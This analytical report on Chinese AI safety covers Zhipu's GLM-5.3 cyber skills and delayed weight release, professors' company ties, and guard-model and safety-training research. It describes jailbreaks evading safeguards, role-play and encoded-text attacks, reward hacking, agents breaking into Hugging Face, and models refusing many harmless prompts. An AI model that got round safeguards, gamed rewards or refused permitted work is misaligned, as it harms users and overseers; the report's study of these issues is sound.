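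Zhipu has also changed how it sells its models. In 2025 almost three-quarters of its revenue came from models it installed on customers' own computers or private clouds. In the first half of 2026, according to Bamboo Works, 86.5% came from its open platform and API, an interface through which customers' software sends requests to models Zhipu runs. Zhipu can check every request and answer on its own platform, which it cannot easily do on a customer's machine, so the change gives it more use for guard models and other filters.

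In its prospectus, Zhipu planned to spend about 70% of the net proceeds of the listing, or HK$2.9 billion, on research into general-purpose models. It planned to divide the rest equally among its model platform, partnerships and investments, and working capital. The prospectus did not list safety as a separate purpose, although the research into general-purpose models could include it.

### What investors learn about safety

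Zhipu's annual results report research spending as a single figure. They do not list safety, coding or image generation separately, so the lack of a safety figure does not mean the company spends nothing on it. Even 1% of the 2025 research budget would be about 32 million yuan, a large sum for a university group.

The management's account of its strategy is more informative. It comes down to one formula:

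AGI commercial value = upper bound of intelligence × token consumption scale

AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that matches or surpasses people at all cognitive tasks. The company expects to earn more by making its models more capable and getting customers to use them more. Doubling either capability or use doubles the value. Safety is not a separate factor, but it could affect use, which a serious accident or a ban would reduce.

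Knowledge Atlas Technology also lists 12 main risks to its business, including competition, dependence on rented computing power, the early state of AGI research and increasingly strict regulation. The list does not include the risk that a model might act against its operators' wishes or help someone commit a serious crime. The company notes that the list is incomplete and refers investors to the longer one in its prospectus. Still, it would probably have included either risk in the short list if it expected that risk to hurt its finances soon.

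For 2026, Zhipu predicted "digital engineers" that plan their own work, perceive their surroundings and have "self-iteration capabilities". The last phrase could mean that an agent corrects its own code, or something closer to a system that improves itself. Either way, people would have to supervise long stretches of work that they had not directed step by step, which is a central problem in longer-horizon alignment. A company that wants to build such agents has its own reasons to fund research on this problem, but Zhipu's annual results contain no evidence that it does.

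### Safety tests before GLM-5.3

ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* reports that Zhipu has publicly said it uses NetEase, a Chinese internet company, to test models for dangerous capabilities before deployment. These tests are frontier risk evaluations, so Zhipu's safety work goes beyond filtering chatbot answers. NetEase has less reason than Zhipu's own developers to overlook a problem, although Zhipu is its customer. Because Zhipu buys at least some of this testing from a commercial supplier, that work doesn't require the Tsinghua group's laboratory.

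The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, which Zhipu had released with open weights on 16 June 2026. CAISI finished its assessment on 8 July and judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. In its full report, CAISI found weaknesses in the safeguards: the model would help an agent develop cyberattacks, and it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models in the comparison. But it appeared to resist attempts to hijack an agent or get round its refusals better than other Chinese open-weight models.

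The second result suggests that Zhipu had put some effort into safeguards. This matters less when people run the model on their own computers, because they can remove the safeguards.

### How GLM-5.3 learned to attack software

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2. Both use the same base model, so GLM-5.3's improvements came entirely from later training. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) describes this training as reinforcement learning on tasks in simulated workspaces. In one task, the model had to find out why a training system had slowed down, speed it up and prove that the output was still as good.

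Zhipu needed more workspaces than its developers could build, so it had AI agents make some of them. A separate grading agent checked that each task was solvable and then scored the model's attempt. Zhipu trusted a grader only if it accepted a correct solution and rejected an untouched or unfinished one. The company also tried to stop reward hacking, in which a model collects the reward without doing the task. Preventing this makes a better coding product, and it is also a problem in longer-horizon alignment because a more capable model might find loopholes that its developers miss.

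Some of the tasks were about computer security. Zhipu deliberately rewarded the model for finding software flaws, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* also reports. The model improved at this, but improved far more at writing exploits, programs that use a flaw to attack a system. In the model card, the company admits that cyber skill "developed faster than we expected".

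The gap is clear in Zhipu's own tests. On CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks about finding known flaws, the score rose from 77.2% for GLM-5.2 to 84.5% for GLM-5.3. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning flaws into attacks, it rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. On ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 solved 130 of 869 tasks within six hours, while GLM-5.2 solved 39. Anthropic's and OpenAI's leading models remained ahead on ExploitBench, with 78.0% and 76.5%. Zhipu ran these tests itself and counted only a single run on CyberGym and ExploitGym, so small differences between models mean little, but chance is unlikely to explain a score that more than doubled.

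### The two-week delay

Zhipu launched GLM-5.3 without releasing its weights, which it promised to publish two weeks later, after more safety evaluation (TechNode, *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark*, 2026; Z.ai is Zhipu's international brand). Selected security partners could test the model in controlled environments. Zhipu also offered to scan open-source software for bugs, and claimed that its models had already found more than 2,400 security flaws. According to Axios, the company conceded that it could not control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public.

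The delay applied only to the weights. Subscribers to Zhipu's coding service and paying API customers could use GLM-5.3 from the start. During the same period, Zhipu confirmed that an anonymous model already popular with developers was GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller related model with 320 billion parameters, compared with GLM-5.3's 753 billion. It published Flash's weights straight away under the MIT licence, which lets people use and change a model almost without restriction. Zhipu did not explain why Flash needed no similar delay. If Flash had much of the larger model's skill at writing exploits, holding back the larger model's weights would have achieved little.

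Zhipu released the full weights on 28 August, two weeks after the launch, according to KIberblick's German-language *GLM-5.3* (2026), though noze's Italian-language *GLM-5.3* gives 25 August. Zhipu dropped the MIT licence it had used for GLM-5.2. A stricter licence can discourage companies from misusing a model, but criminals can ignore it. The hardware requirement is probably a bigger obstacle for them. KIberblick puts the minimum at 217 GB, which is far more than an ordinary laptop can handle but well within reach of an organised group.

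After the release, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got round the safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against protected versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic, which published the study, sells a competing model with closed weights and benefits if customers see open ones as dangerous. But the result fits CAISI's earlier finding that GLM-5.2 would help develop attacks.

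### A safety decision or a short postponement

There is a good case for treating the delay as a real safety decision. Zhipu announced the danger itself and published the scores that revealed it. It also accepted a disadvantage against rivals such as Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which was then competing with GLM-5.3 for first place among open-weight models. GLM-5.3 launched only 59 days after GLM-5.2, so the two-week delay was about a quarter of the time between the two flagships. Zhipu's reputation also depends partly on open releases, and it boasts in its annual results of leading the global open-source rankings.

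But the delay probably cost Zhipu little in sales, because the platform and API brought in most of its revenue by then and both stayed open. A company that wanted to reassure governments and still earn money from the model would have done much the same. Zhipu may have had both motives, and the public evidence does not separate them.

The timetable is a stronger reason for doubt. Before the extra evaluation was complete, Zhipu announced when it would publish the weights, and it then published them on time or slightly early. The evaluation could have changed that decision only if Zhipu was prepared to delay or cancel the release over bad results, and it named no test score that would have made it do so. The model card describes in detail how the company measured coding and cyber skill but includes no results from the safety evaluation. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether the two weeks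 improved the safeguards that Fasano and colleagues later got past easily.

Fasano and colleagues report that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits on its own. They cite CAISI's September assessment, which also ranked it first in cyber skill among open-weight models. Some observers had thought the danger was exaggerated, and there was a sensible reason for caution in August, though it is much weaker now. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points to a joint test in July by the American and British AI safety institutes, in which Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on a target in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. The most capable closed models, without their safeguards, did so in 20 tasks on average. Kimi K3 still scored 32.2% on ExploitBench in Zhipu's comparison, so a model can earn a fair score there without completing a serious attack.

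Defenders also benefit from the model, and strict safeguards can hinder them. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the site where many developers publish their models, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because the guardrails on American models had blocked its requests. Zhipu's partners could also use the two-week delay to look for flaws before attackers had the weights. How much this helped depends on how many flaws they found and how quickly software makers repaired them, and two weeks is a short time to repair software that runs on many different systems.

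The delay looks like a real but narrow safety decision. It gave defenders a brief head start on one kind of misuse, but it left Zhipu without a stated rule for the next model that turns out more dangerous than planned. The known steps were all evaluations, guardrails or access controls, and none addressed the longer-term problem of why rewarding a model for one skill had produced so much of another.

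University researchers could study that problem without Zhipu's permission, because the weights of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 are public. The two models differ only in their later training. A group with enough computing power could compare them to see what changed, then repeat part of the training without the security tasks. If exploit skill still rose, general coding practice would be the likely cause, and developers could not prevent the problem just by removing a few tasks. Tang's group at Tsinghua would have an advantage because it has people who know how the company trained the models, but they would also be investigating a product whose success matters to their own professor.

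## Professors with company posts and the firms they founded

Tang Jie, the Tsinghua professor who co-founded Zhipu, is one of several Chinese AI researchers who work for a university and a company at the same time. Their careers provide a rough test of whether company roles influence what professors research, or whether the professors who take these roles already worked on topics that suit companies. If the influence is strong, a professor's topics should move towards guardrails after the company role begins.

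The table gives the four researchers, apart from Tang, whose roles are best documented.

| Researcher | University position | Company role | Company founded | What the company sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu Jun | Professor, Tsinghua | Founder and chief scientist, Shengshu | 2023 | Video generation |
| Huang Minlie | Head of the Conversational AI group, Tsinghua | Founder, Lingxin | Late 2021 | Emotional support and mental health screening |
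| Yang Yaodong | Assistant professor, Peking University | Chief scientist, PsiBot | September 2024 | Robots, robotic hands and data-collection gloves |
| Li Xiaojian | Doctoral candidate, Tsinghua | Founder and chief executive, Fangcun Leap | No date given | Probably AI evaluation and agent safety |

### Companies that sell safety

RealAI is a Tsinghua spin-off whose main business is AI safety. According to RealAI (2025), the company was founded in July 2018 and originated in the university's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Zhu directs the institute's centre for basic theory, according to his university profile (Tsinghua University, *ZHU Jun*). Dong Yinpeng, who took his doctorate under Zhu, worked with a co-author from RealAI on the benchmark of image classifiers mentioned earlier. These facts connect Zhu's group to the company but do not establish that he holds a post there, so the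 table lists only his role at Shengshu.

RealAI's products are guardrails or tests that support them. According to ChinaTalk, the company attacks a model with hostile inputs to find weaknesses, measures how reliably the model copes, filters its content and monitors it after launch. It also helps customers with government registration on request. In 2024 it launched RealBelieve, which checks whether faces in a video stream are real and warns people about AI-generated content as they browse the web, according to TMTPost's *China's RealAI Launches World's First Real-Time AI Content Detection Tool*.

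ChinaTalk credits the company with work beyond its main products, including high-quality safety papers and services on interpretability and loss of control. Its chief executive, Tian Tian, told TMTPost that safe superintelligence would require a comprehensive safety system and that people might not get a second chance to build one. He also said that few organisations use large models for serious tasks because they do not trust them, so safer models would find more customers. That is an argument for guardrails in particular, since a bank or ministry needs to trust the model it uses now.

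RealAI also emphasised products in its 2025 recruitment notice, which advertised for engineers to work on its own large-model platform and on computer vision tasks such as generating images, detecting fakes and moderating content. The company claimed several hundred clients, including ministries and state-owned companies, compared with the "over 100" that Tian gave in 2024. But when ChinaTalk asked about customer numbers in this market, it got no answer. Some of RealAI's clients may buy only its specialised language models, so the total could overstate how much safety work it sells.

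SenseTime, an AI company listed in Hong Kong, has signed a cooperation agreement with RealAI. ChinaTalk reports the agreement but gives no price or list of tasks. If RealAI tests SenseTime's models, it could find faults that the developers missed, but it would be judging a business partner, as NetEase does when it tests Zhipu's models.

A company that sells safety earns more when customers and regulators worry about AI, which gives it a reason to look for new dangers. It also needs repeat customers, and a customer in a hurry to launch a chatbot may prefer a lenient tester. Public investors could reduce the pressure to make quick sales. *AI Technology Provider RealAI Completes New Round of Strategic Financing* (Notrice, 2024) reports that one such investor, a Beijing city fund for the AI industry, joined a financing round for RealAI. However, RealAI planned to use the money to develop its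 security products and bring controllable models to market, so the public investment was also meant to fund commercial products.

Li's company, Fangcun Leap, probably works in the same field. In *Beyond Kimi K3* (2026), a podcast from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), Li and a Tsinghua law and policy scholar discussed how safety testing had changed across 60 system cards and how AI could be used to repair faulty tests. They also introduced a framework for governing AI agents with four layers of threats. Most of this concerns evaluation and systems already in use. As a student, Li may be in a weaker position than a professor with a company, because his degree depends on work that the university accepts as research, whatever his customers want.

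Safety companies can also help write the rules that create demand for their services. CSET's translation of a Chinese safety standard for generative AI lists RealAI among the organisations that probably helped draft it. The list also includes ModelBest, a language model developer linked to the Tsinghua computer scientist Liu Zhiyuan. The comparison of careers could include Liu's papers if a university or company record confirmed his role and when it began.

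Zhou Bowen has more say over future standards. He directs Shanghai AI Laboratory, and in March 2026 he became chair of a new AI safety working group at TC260, China's main AI safety standards body, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. Both posts are public, so he too would belong in the comparison only if he also had a company role. At the group's first meeting, he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". Four days later TC260 published its priorities for 2026, including guardrails, agent safety and the protection of personal data. A state standards body can therefore emphasise safeguards for current products without a company partner choosing its topics.

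### Companies that sell models, counselling and robots

Zhu founded Shengshu in 2023 with a core team from the same Tsinghua institute that set up RealAI, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Startup ShengShu Bags USD293 Million in Alibaba Cloud-Led Fundraiser*. In April 2024 the company launched Vidu, which turned a text prompt into a 16-second video. At the time, the state newspaper Global Times listed Zhu as vice dean of the institute and chief scientist of Shengshu. Vidu's developers had proposed its design in September 2022, before the company existed. Shengshu has since added Motus, a model for systems that act in the physical world.

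Shengshu sells a video generator, and RealAI sells software that detects generated video. Researchers who understand the generator could help improve the detector. But customers who pay for realistic video may not want every clip flagged, so the two companies' interests in accurate detection partly conflict. Shengshu's main incentive is to make its models more capable, and it needs them to be safe enough to satisfy regulators and avoid a scandal.

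Huang's company, Lingxin, grew out of research on emotional conversation. In 2017 his work on the Emotional Chatting Machine, a program trained on 23,000 sentences from Chinese social media that people had labelled by emotion, attracted international news coverage. Tsinghua University's *How can artificial intelligence manage emotional conversations?* describes how Huang and a Tsinghua colleague then started Lingxin to sell their group's chatbot models. TechNode's *Chinese tech firm Zhipu AI reportedly acquires AI startup Ling Xin Intelligence* (2023) dates the founding to late 2021. Zhipu invested in Lingxin in 2021 and again in 2023, and had reportedly bought the whole company by September 2023. The purchase may help explain why Huang is an author of Zhipu's GLM-5 report.

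Lingxin now supplies schools with soundproof cabins where students can talk to an AI system anonymously, according to Caixin's *Can AI Therapists Read Your Mind?* (2026). The system also sends alerts when a student may be in crisis. Huang said in December 2025 that the company's agent had screened 150,000 students in four days. If it flagged only 1% of them, the schools would have to follow up 1,500 cases. False alarms would take up counsellors' time and a student could die if a case were missed, so the company has a strong commercial reason to make its crisis alerts accurate.

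PsiBot builds robots for warehouses and factories. Its three founders all have experience in robotics, and one, Wang Qibin, runs the company. Yang is not a founder, but according to Gasgoo's *Why Did State-Backed Capital Collectively Bet on This Robotics Startup?*, PsiBot appointed him chief scientist. The company raised 2 billion yuan from investors including several state funds, and planned to spend it on its logistics business and on collecting data. Workers wear PsiBot's gloves as they handle goods, and their recorded movements become training data for robots.

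PsiBot and Peking University have a joint laboratory to advance the company's own models and software, according to the World Robot Conference's exhibitor entry, *Shanghai PsiBot Intelligent Technology Co., Ltd*. *DexGraspVLA* (Zhong, Huang and colleagues, February 2025) describes a system for picking up objects with a robotic hand. One model reads an instruction such as "clear the table" and draws a box around the next object. A second model controls the arm and fingers, while the first checks once a second whether the grasp has worked. The robot succeeded in 90.8% of attempts in cluttered scenes that covered 1,287 new combinations of objects, lighting and backgrounds.

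All seven authors, including Yang, list the joint laboratory as an affiliation. The paper is capability work, because its main comparison measures successful grasps. Safety has a narrow meaning in PsiBot's sales material. PsiBot (2026) advertises accuracy of up to 99.9%, 30 days of continuous operation and an emergency stop button in its product manual. PsiBot would quickly lose customers if its robots dropped parcels, so it has a good reason to pay for reliability, but much less reason to study whether a language model deceives its supervisors.

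### Research topics before and after

Yang's career is the most useful test, because he worked on alignment before he joined PsiBot. An old Peking University profile, *Yaodong Yang*, lists reinforcement learning, game theory and multi-agent systems, in which several AI systems cooperate or compete. It mentions a 2022 award but no alignment research. By December 2023, nine months before PsiBot was founded, a conference biography, SCAI's *Yaodong YANG* (2023), included alignment among his three fields and named him as head of the university's alignment and interaction laboratory.

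The Berggruen Institute's biography of Yaodong Yang for a 2024–2025 fellowship still features alignment prominently, describing his focus as safe interaction between people and AI and the alignment of AI with human values. It also lists robotics among his subjects and mentions a second safety post, as chief scientist for language model safety at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

Yang's team was already working on robotics in 2022, two years before PsiBot was founded, when it won a competition in controlling a dexterous hand. The company appears to list that prize among its own honours. It also claims a best-paper award from ACL 2025, without naming the paper. ACL is a conference on language processing, so the award was probably for university research on language models rather than for the company's robotics. If so, Yang's group was still producing prize-winning language research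 after PsiBot was founded, and the company was using it for publicity.

Zhu's safety research has moved from images to language, but its general aim looks similar. Before Zhu founded Shengshu, his student Dong was comparing attacks on image classifiers. Afterwards Zhu co-wrote *STAIR* (2025), in which a language model works through a request step by step, turns to safety-focused reasoning if a risk comes up, and then answers or politely refuses. The bibliography of *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) lists Zhu last of *STAIR*'s ten authors.

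Both projects try to make models reliable against attack or misuse, which makes them close to guardrails. Neither is about video, which suggests that Zhu has not set his safety agenda around Shengshu's product. GESDA's short profile *Jun Zhu* (2025), from two years after he founded the company, still includes adversarial robustness (resistance to deliberately misleading inputs) among his interests.

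Huang studied emotional conversation before he founded Lingxin, and he still works on dialogue and sentiment, according to SCAI's conference biography *Minlie HUANG* (2025). His discussions of safety have mostly focused on chatbot users. He wanted human supervision, early detection of suicidal thoughts, and chatbots that help people deal with others instead of making them dependent. Crisis alerts are a product based on part of this. His career comes closest to the pattern that critics of company ties would expect, but the subject he chose in 2017 already led towards safeguards for users.

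All three professors' research preceded the company that turned it into a product, by about a year for Shengshu, two years for PsiBot and four for Lingxin. This fits the idea that companies form around existing research better than the idea that they change what professors study. None of the three clearly gave up longer-term alignment research for work on guardrails, and only Yang had made alignment a main field before the company was founded.

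But three careers are too few to settle the question. If each professor's topics were equally likely to move towards or away from guardrails for unrelated reasons, all three would move the same way a quarter of the time. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022, shortly before Zhu founded Shengshu, also changed what many AI researchers worked on, so his move from image classifiers to language models could have happened without the company.

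The professors also had company ties before they joined start-ups. Yang had been a principal researcher at Huawei's British operation and a manager at the insurer AIG. Huang has collaborated with companies including Microsoft, Google, Tencent, Baidu and Samsung. Zhu holds a professorship named after Bosch, the German engineering company, according to Tsinghua University (2026). A comparison that dates company ties from the day a professor joins a start-up would miss these earlier ones.

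Professors also lead several teams, whose members later leave. Dong became an assistant professor at Tsinghua in February 2025 and lists the safety and alignment of large models among his fields, according to Tsinghua University's *Yinpeng DONG*. Two months later, he and others released RealSafe-R1, a safety-trained version of a DeepSeek model, without Zhu as an author. The number of safety papers by Zhu could therefore fall because a former student has taken over the work.

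Biographies are an even rougher guide, because they are tailored to their audiences. A professor's biography is likely to mention alignment research at an AI governance conference and mechanical hands when the reader is a robotics investor. The before-and-after count of papers described earlier, comparing Yang with an alignment researcher of similar age who has no company, would be stronger evidence.

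### Arguments for and against dual posts

Dual posts can give researchers models, data and engineers that a university cannot afford. According to Gasgoo, PsiBot built a data set of tens of thousands of hours of hand movements in 2025 and aimed to pass a million hours in 2026. A robotics group without a company could hardly collect that much. In principle, safety researchers could use such data to study how robots behave when an instruction is dangerous or unclear.

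The case is less clear for language models. Yang took a leading role in alignment and open-source work for Baichuan2, a commercial model, and for two other models. Researchers who work with a model's developer can change how the model learns, while outsiders can usually test only the finished product. But Yang's fellowship biography lists no post at Baichuan, the model's developer, so researchers may be able to get this access by collaborating on a single project. A permanent role or a shareholding would be harder to justify just to study a model.

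A company can also test a safeguard on far more people than a laboratory can recruit. Huang's group tried its Emohaa chatbot on 134 people for two weeks, and those who used it reported less depression, anxiety and insomnia. Anxiety and insomnia returned more slowly over the next three weeks for those who could also talk to it freely. Lingxin's school screening involved over a thousand times as many people, so rare failures would be much easier to find if the company let researchers examine the results.

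The same trial involved a conflict of interest, because Huang and a colleague had started a company to sell the group's chatbot models and a good result could help them commercially. That doesn't make the result wrong, and Huang recommended human supervision. But his group would have had more to lose than an outside team from publishing a failure. Safety papers carry the same risk when a professor tests a filter that his own company sells, because how good the filter looks can depend on which test questions he chooses.

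Company posts also take time away from university work. Yang has had roles at a university, a state-backed institute and a company, while Zhu has combined his chair and his company with senior academic administration. If outside work took two days a week, a professor would have three left for teaching, supervision and research. Students may then depend more on company engineers for advice and pick topics those engineers understand. The burden is lighter when someone else runs the company, as Wang does at PsiBot. KrASIA's *Entrepreneurship is like “playing a game,” says Spirit AI co-founder Gao Yang*, an interview with a robotics founder who came from academic research, notes that scientists who start companies often face doubts.

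The benefits and risks of a professor's company post depend on what the company sells. A safety company may fund the professor's safety research because it overlaps with the product, but it also has the most to gain from a flattering result. A professor at a robotics or video company has less reason to distort a paper on language model alignment, but the company also has less reason to fund that research, and work on the product takes time away from it. For longer-horizon research, lost time may be the greater danger, because few companies sell anything that depends on the results.

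### What universities disclose

The rules for part-time posts described earlier call for notices inside the university. The Shanghai rule would not automatically cover Zhu, Huang or Yang, who work in Beijing, and Beijing's rule applies to city-run universities, which do not include Tsinghua or Peking University. Public disclosure seems to vary between profiles. Peking University's *Wang, He* names Galbot, a robotics company that Wang founded and where Wang serves as chief technology officer. Tsinghua University's *Guyue Zhou* likewise lists Zhou's post as chief scientist of DISCOVER Robotics.

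Yang's old Peking University profile does not mention PsiBot, and Zhu's profile at a Tsinghua governance institute lists no company. Both pages look several years out of date, and Yang's was probably written before PsiBot existed, so neither omission is evidence of concealment. But readers can't rely on university websites to find out who has a company role.

Research papers can be more informative. *DexGraspVLA*, for example, lists the joint laboratory as an affiliation under its title. But an affiliation does not show whether an author also owns shares in the company.

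## Guardrails and safety training built by companies and university partners

Affiliations on papers and software releases also show who built some of China's best-known safeguards for language models. Some of these safeguards are separate guard models, while others use safety training to make the chatbot itself refuse or redirect dangerous requests. University researchers worked with companies on four prominent safety-training projects in 2025. Alibaba's guard models have no listed university affiliation, so they give some idea of what a company builds alone.

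### DeepSeek-R1-Safe

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, and companies across China soon began to adapt it. In September Huawei and Zhejiang University released DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a full-size version with extra safety training. DeepSeek was apparently not involved, according to The Standard's *China's Huawei co-develops DeepSeek model, improves censoring*.

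Zhejiang University and Huawei's software page for the project, *DeepSeek-R1-Safe 框架* ("DeepSeek-R1-Safe framework"), credits the university's school of cyberspace security and describes four steps. The developers first built training examples in Chinese and English that contain reasoning about a request's risk and a safe reply. They trained the model on such examples, then used reinforcement learning to reward safer behaviour. Finally, they tested its safety and general ability.

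The developers based their examples on Chinese and foreign law and on "core values", which in Chinese official usage means the socialist values that the state promotes. Huawei's list of common harms includes toxic speech, incitement to crime and politically sensitive content. The model's safety score therefore rises when it declines to discuss politics, as it does when it refuses to help with a fraud. Huawei's overall result does not show how much of the score comes from each kind of refusal.

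Huawei reported that its "safe" DeepSeek model had a success rate of nearly 100% against common harmful requests covering 14 types of threat (Jackson, 2025, *Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model to Meet China's AI Content Rules*). The rate fell to about 40% when testers disguised the requests, such as through role play or encoded text, and the overall score was 83%. If that score is a simple average, about 72% of the test requests were undisguised. An equal mix would have given 70%. A person determined to misuse the model would disguise every request, so the 40% rate is more relevant to deliberate misuse.

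The safety training lowered the model's performance by less than 1% on tests of knowledge, mathematical reasoning and counterfactual writing. All these figures come from Huawei. They do not include the share of harmless requests that the model now refuses, which matters because a model can score very well on harmful requests by refusing anything that sounds risky. Anyone can download the weights, but the developers specify at least eight of Huawei's Atlas 800T A2 servers to run them, so an independent check would be expensive.

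Huawei also had a commercial reason for the project, which used 1,000 of its Ascend chips. About a month earlier, as Jackson notes, the Financial Times had reported that DeepSeek had tried to build its next model on Huawei's chips and gone back to Nvidia's after technical problems. DeepSeek-R1-Safe doesn't prove that Huawei had solved those problems, because adding safety training to a finished model is a much smaller job than training a new one.

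### STAIR and RealSafe-R1

*STAIR* proposes having the model reason about a request before it replies, because ordinary refusal training may change little more than the first words of an answer. The researchers came from Tsinghua, RealAI, Beihang University, Alibaba and the model developer Baichuan. Zhu Jun and Dong Yinpeng each listed both Tsinghua and RealAI as affiliations, so Zhu had a declared tie to RealAI as well as his role at Shengshu.

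The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite answers as a series of titled reasoning steps, using 10,000 examples about safety and 10,000 about ordinary requests. They then trained two small open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2, to follow that format.

Each model then produced further training material through a tree search. It proposed several possible next steps in its reasoning, followed them to a final answer, and rated that answer for helpfulness (H) and safety (S) on scales from −1 to 1. The reward combined the two ratings:

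R = S × H + 2S

A safe and fully helpful answer (S = 1, H = 1) gets a reward of 3, and a safe but unhelpful refusal (S = 1, H = −1) gets 1. Detailed help with a crime (S = −1, H = 1) gets −3, and an unsafe, unhelpful answer (S = −1, H = −1) gets −1. Any safe answer therefore scores higher than any unsafe one, and more help lowers an unsafe answer's score. The search passes each reward back to the steps that led to the answer, and training makes the better steps more likely. The researchers ran three rounds of this process.

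They tested the result on StrongREJECT, a set of malicious requests, which they disguised in two ways. The Llama model's score rose from 0.41 to 0.88, where 1 is best, while the strongest rival training method reached 0.73. When a separate scoring model chose between several lines of reasoning, the Llama model reached 0.94, about the same as Anthropic's Claude 3.5. This selection step requires extra computation for each reply. Anthropic has since replaced Claude 3.5 several times.

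The model also became more useful. In a general test of helpfulness, its win rate against GPT-4 rose from 26% to 39%, and it did slightly better at school mathematics. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data cut the win rate to 9%. The gain in usefulness is probably the most valuable result for a company, because a safer chatbot is hard to sell if it annoys its users.

Two months later, Zhang Yichi, the first author of that paper, and other researchers tried a simpler method on DeepSeek's models. *RealSafe-R1* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) lists Tsinghua, RealAI, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Beihang as affiliations. The researchers had noticed that R1 often recognised a danger in its reasoning but helped anyway. They gave R1 harmful requests with an instruction to refuse whenever it found an obvious risk, and discarded any reply that did not clearly refuse. This left 15,000 examples,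 a third of them responses to disguised requests. They then trained smaller versions of R1, with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, to imitate these examples.

The largest model's harmfulness score on undisguised StrongREJECT requests fell from 0.25 to zero. On requests disguised by two methods, it fell from 0.73 to 0.27 for one and from 0.61 to 0.10 for the other. The model's average ability score rose slightly, from 69.7 to 70.3. It lost about 3 points on the AIME mathematics competition and gained almost 8 on a test of truthfulness.

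The safer models also refused many harmless requests. On XSTest, a benchmark that includes 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the refusal rate rose from 4.8% to 18.8% for the 32-billion-parameter model and from 8.4% to 88.8% for the 7-billion-parameter model. Zhang and colleagues describe the increase in refusals as slight, which understates both results. XSTest's prompts are designed to expose this fault, so the 7-billion-parameter model would not refuse nine in ten ordinary questions, but it would frustrate a programmer who asked how to kill a frozen program.

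RealSafe-R1 suggests that its models refused too much because their training set contained no harmless requests. Half of STAIR's starting data concerned ordinary helpfulness, which may explain why its models stayed useful. A company could test this cheaply by adding harmless requests to the RealSafe-R1 training set and retraining the models.

### Oyster-I

Refusal can also fail people who mean no harm. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Oyster-I* that most safety methods concentrate on malicious users, although people who need help ask risky questions too. If someone in distress asks which dose of a medicine is dangerous, a chatbot that only apologises leaves them to search elsewhere. Their method, constructive safety alignment, aims to guide vulnerable users towards a safe outcome. It uses game theory to anticipate how a person may respond, and searches for the boundary between acceptable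 help and harm.

Oyster-I is harder to test than models trained to refuse. A program can detect refusals by searching for apologies, but judging whether advice helped a distressed person may take a clinician. An attacker could also pretend to be vulnerable, so the model has to recognise when sympathetic wording hides a request for harmful details. Alibaba has a commercial interest in solving these problems, since users are more likely to return to a chatbot that helps them than to one that refuses.

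Duan Ranjie, the first author, listed both Alibaba and Tsinghua as affiliations on the STAIR paper. Zhu, Dong and Zhang also worked on both projects. These few people connected Tsinghua, RealAI and Alibaba in safety research, although such research was not the stated purpose of any joint laboratory Alibaba had announced with a university.

### How guard models work

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), credited only to Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes a guard model that labels content as safe, controversial or unsafe. The controversial label covers content that some services would allow and others would not, such as a violent scene that suits an adult fiction site but not a homework app. Qwen3Guard treats controversial content as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode.

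The developers trained it on more than 1.19 million examples, about 27% in Chinese and 22% in English. Some came in pairs with similar wording, such as a question about making a bomb and another about making a cake, so that the model would not learn to flag the word "make" itself. To find controversial cases, the team split the data in half and trained a stricter and a more lenient model on each half. Each pair of models then labelled the half it had not been trained on, and the team marked an example as controversial when the two models gave it different labels.

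One version of Qwen3Guard checks a complete prompt or answer. But chatbots usually display answers as they generate them, so the user may read something harmful before the check runs. A second version adds a small classifier that scores each token as it appears, which lets the service stop an answer partway through. This version is slightly less accurate because it has to classify an answer before the answer is complete.

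*YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes a more adjustable system. It comes from a team called Alibaba-AAIG, probably the AI governance laboratory that Alibaba announced in 2021. The guard model's first token gives its decision, and the probability of that token serves as a confidence score. A company can block a message immediately if the score passes a chosen threshold, or let the guard model continue and explain its judgement. The company can also add or change a risk category with a written instruction, without retraining the model.

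The team trained YuFeng-XGuard on 2.8 million examples covering 28 categories, from drug crimes to unqualified medical advice. It also taught the model to allow answers that handle a risky question helpfully. Without that training, a filter could block the constructive replies that Oyster-I's developers wanted a chatbot to give.

*PGuard* (2026) describes the same team's newer system, a small add-on that converts the chatbot's internal states, the numbers it computes as it processes each token, into risk scores. It does not need a second model to read the text. On a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters, the add-on increased response times by only 0.82% to 2.26%. The developers suggest using it to check all traffic and sending only flagged messages to a slower guard model that can reason about them.

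None of the three guard models lists a university partner, though all are close to something a company could ship. If companies mainly wanted academics to build product filters, more work like this would probably list universities. Alibaba may instead use its own engineers for filters and collaborate with academics on new training methods, but three systems from one company are weak evidence. University work can also reach a product without a partnership. For example, YuFeng-XGuard's developers translated BeaverTails, a public safety data set from Peking University researchers, to improve the model in other languages.

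### Why small improvements matter

Companies care about small differences between guard models because their chatbots receive so many harmless prompts. Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 harmful prompts and 990,000 harmless ones in a day. A guard model that catches 90% of the harmful prompts and wrongly blocks 2% of the harmless ones would stop 9,000 harmful prompts and 19,800 harmless ones.

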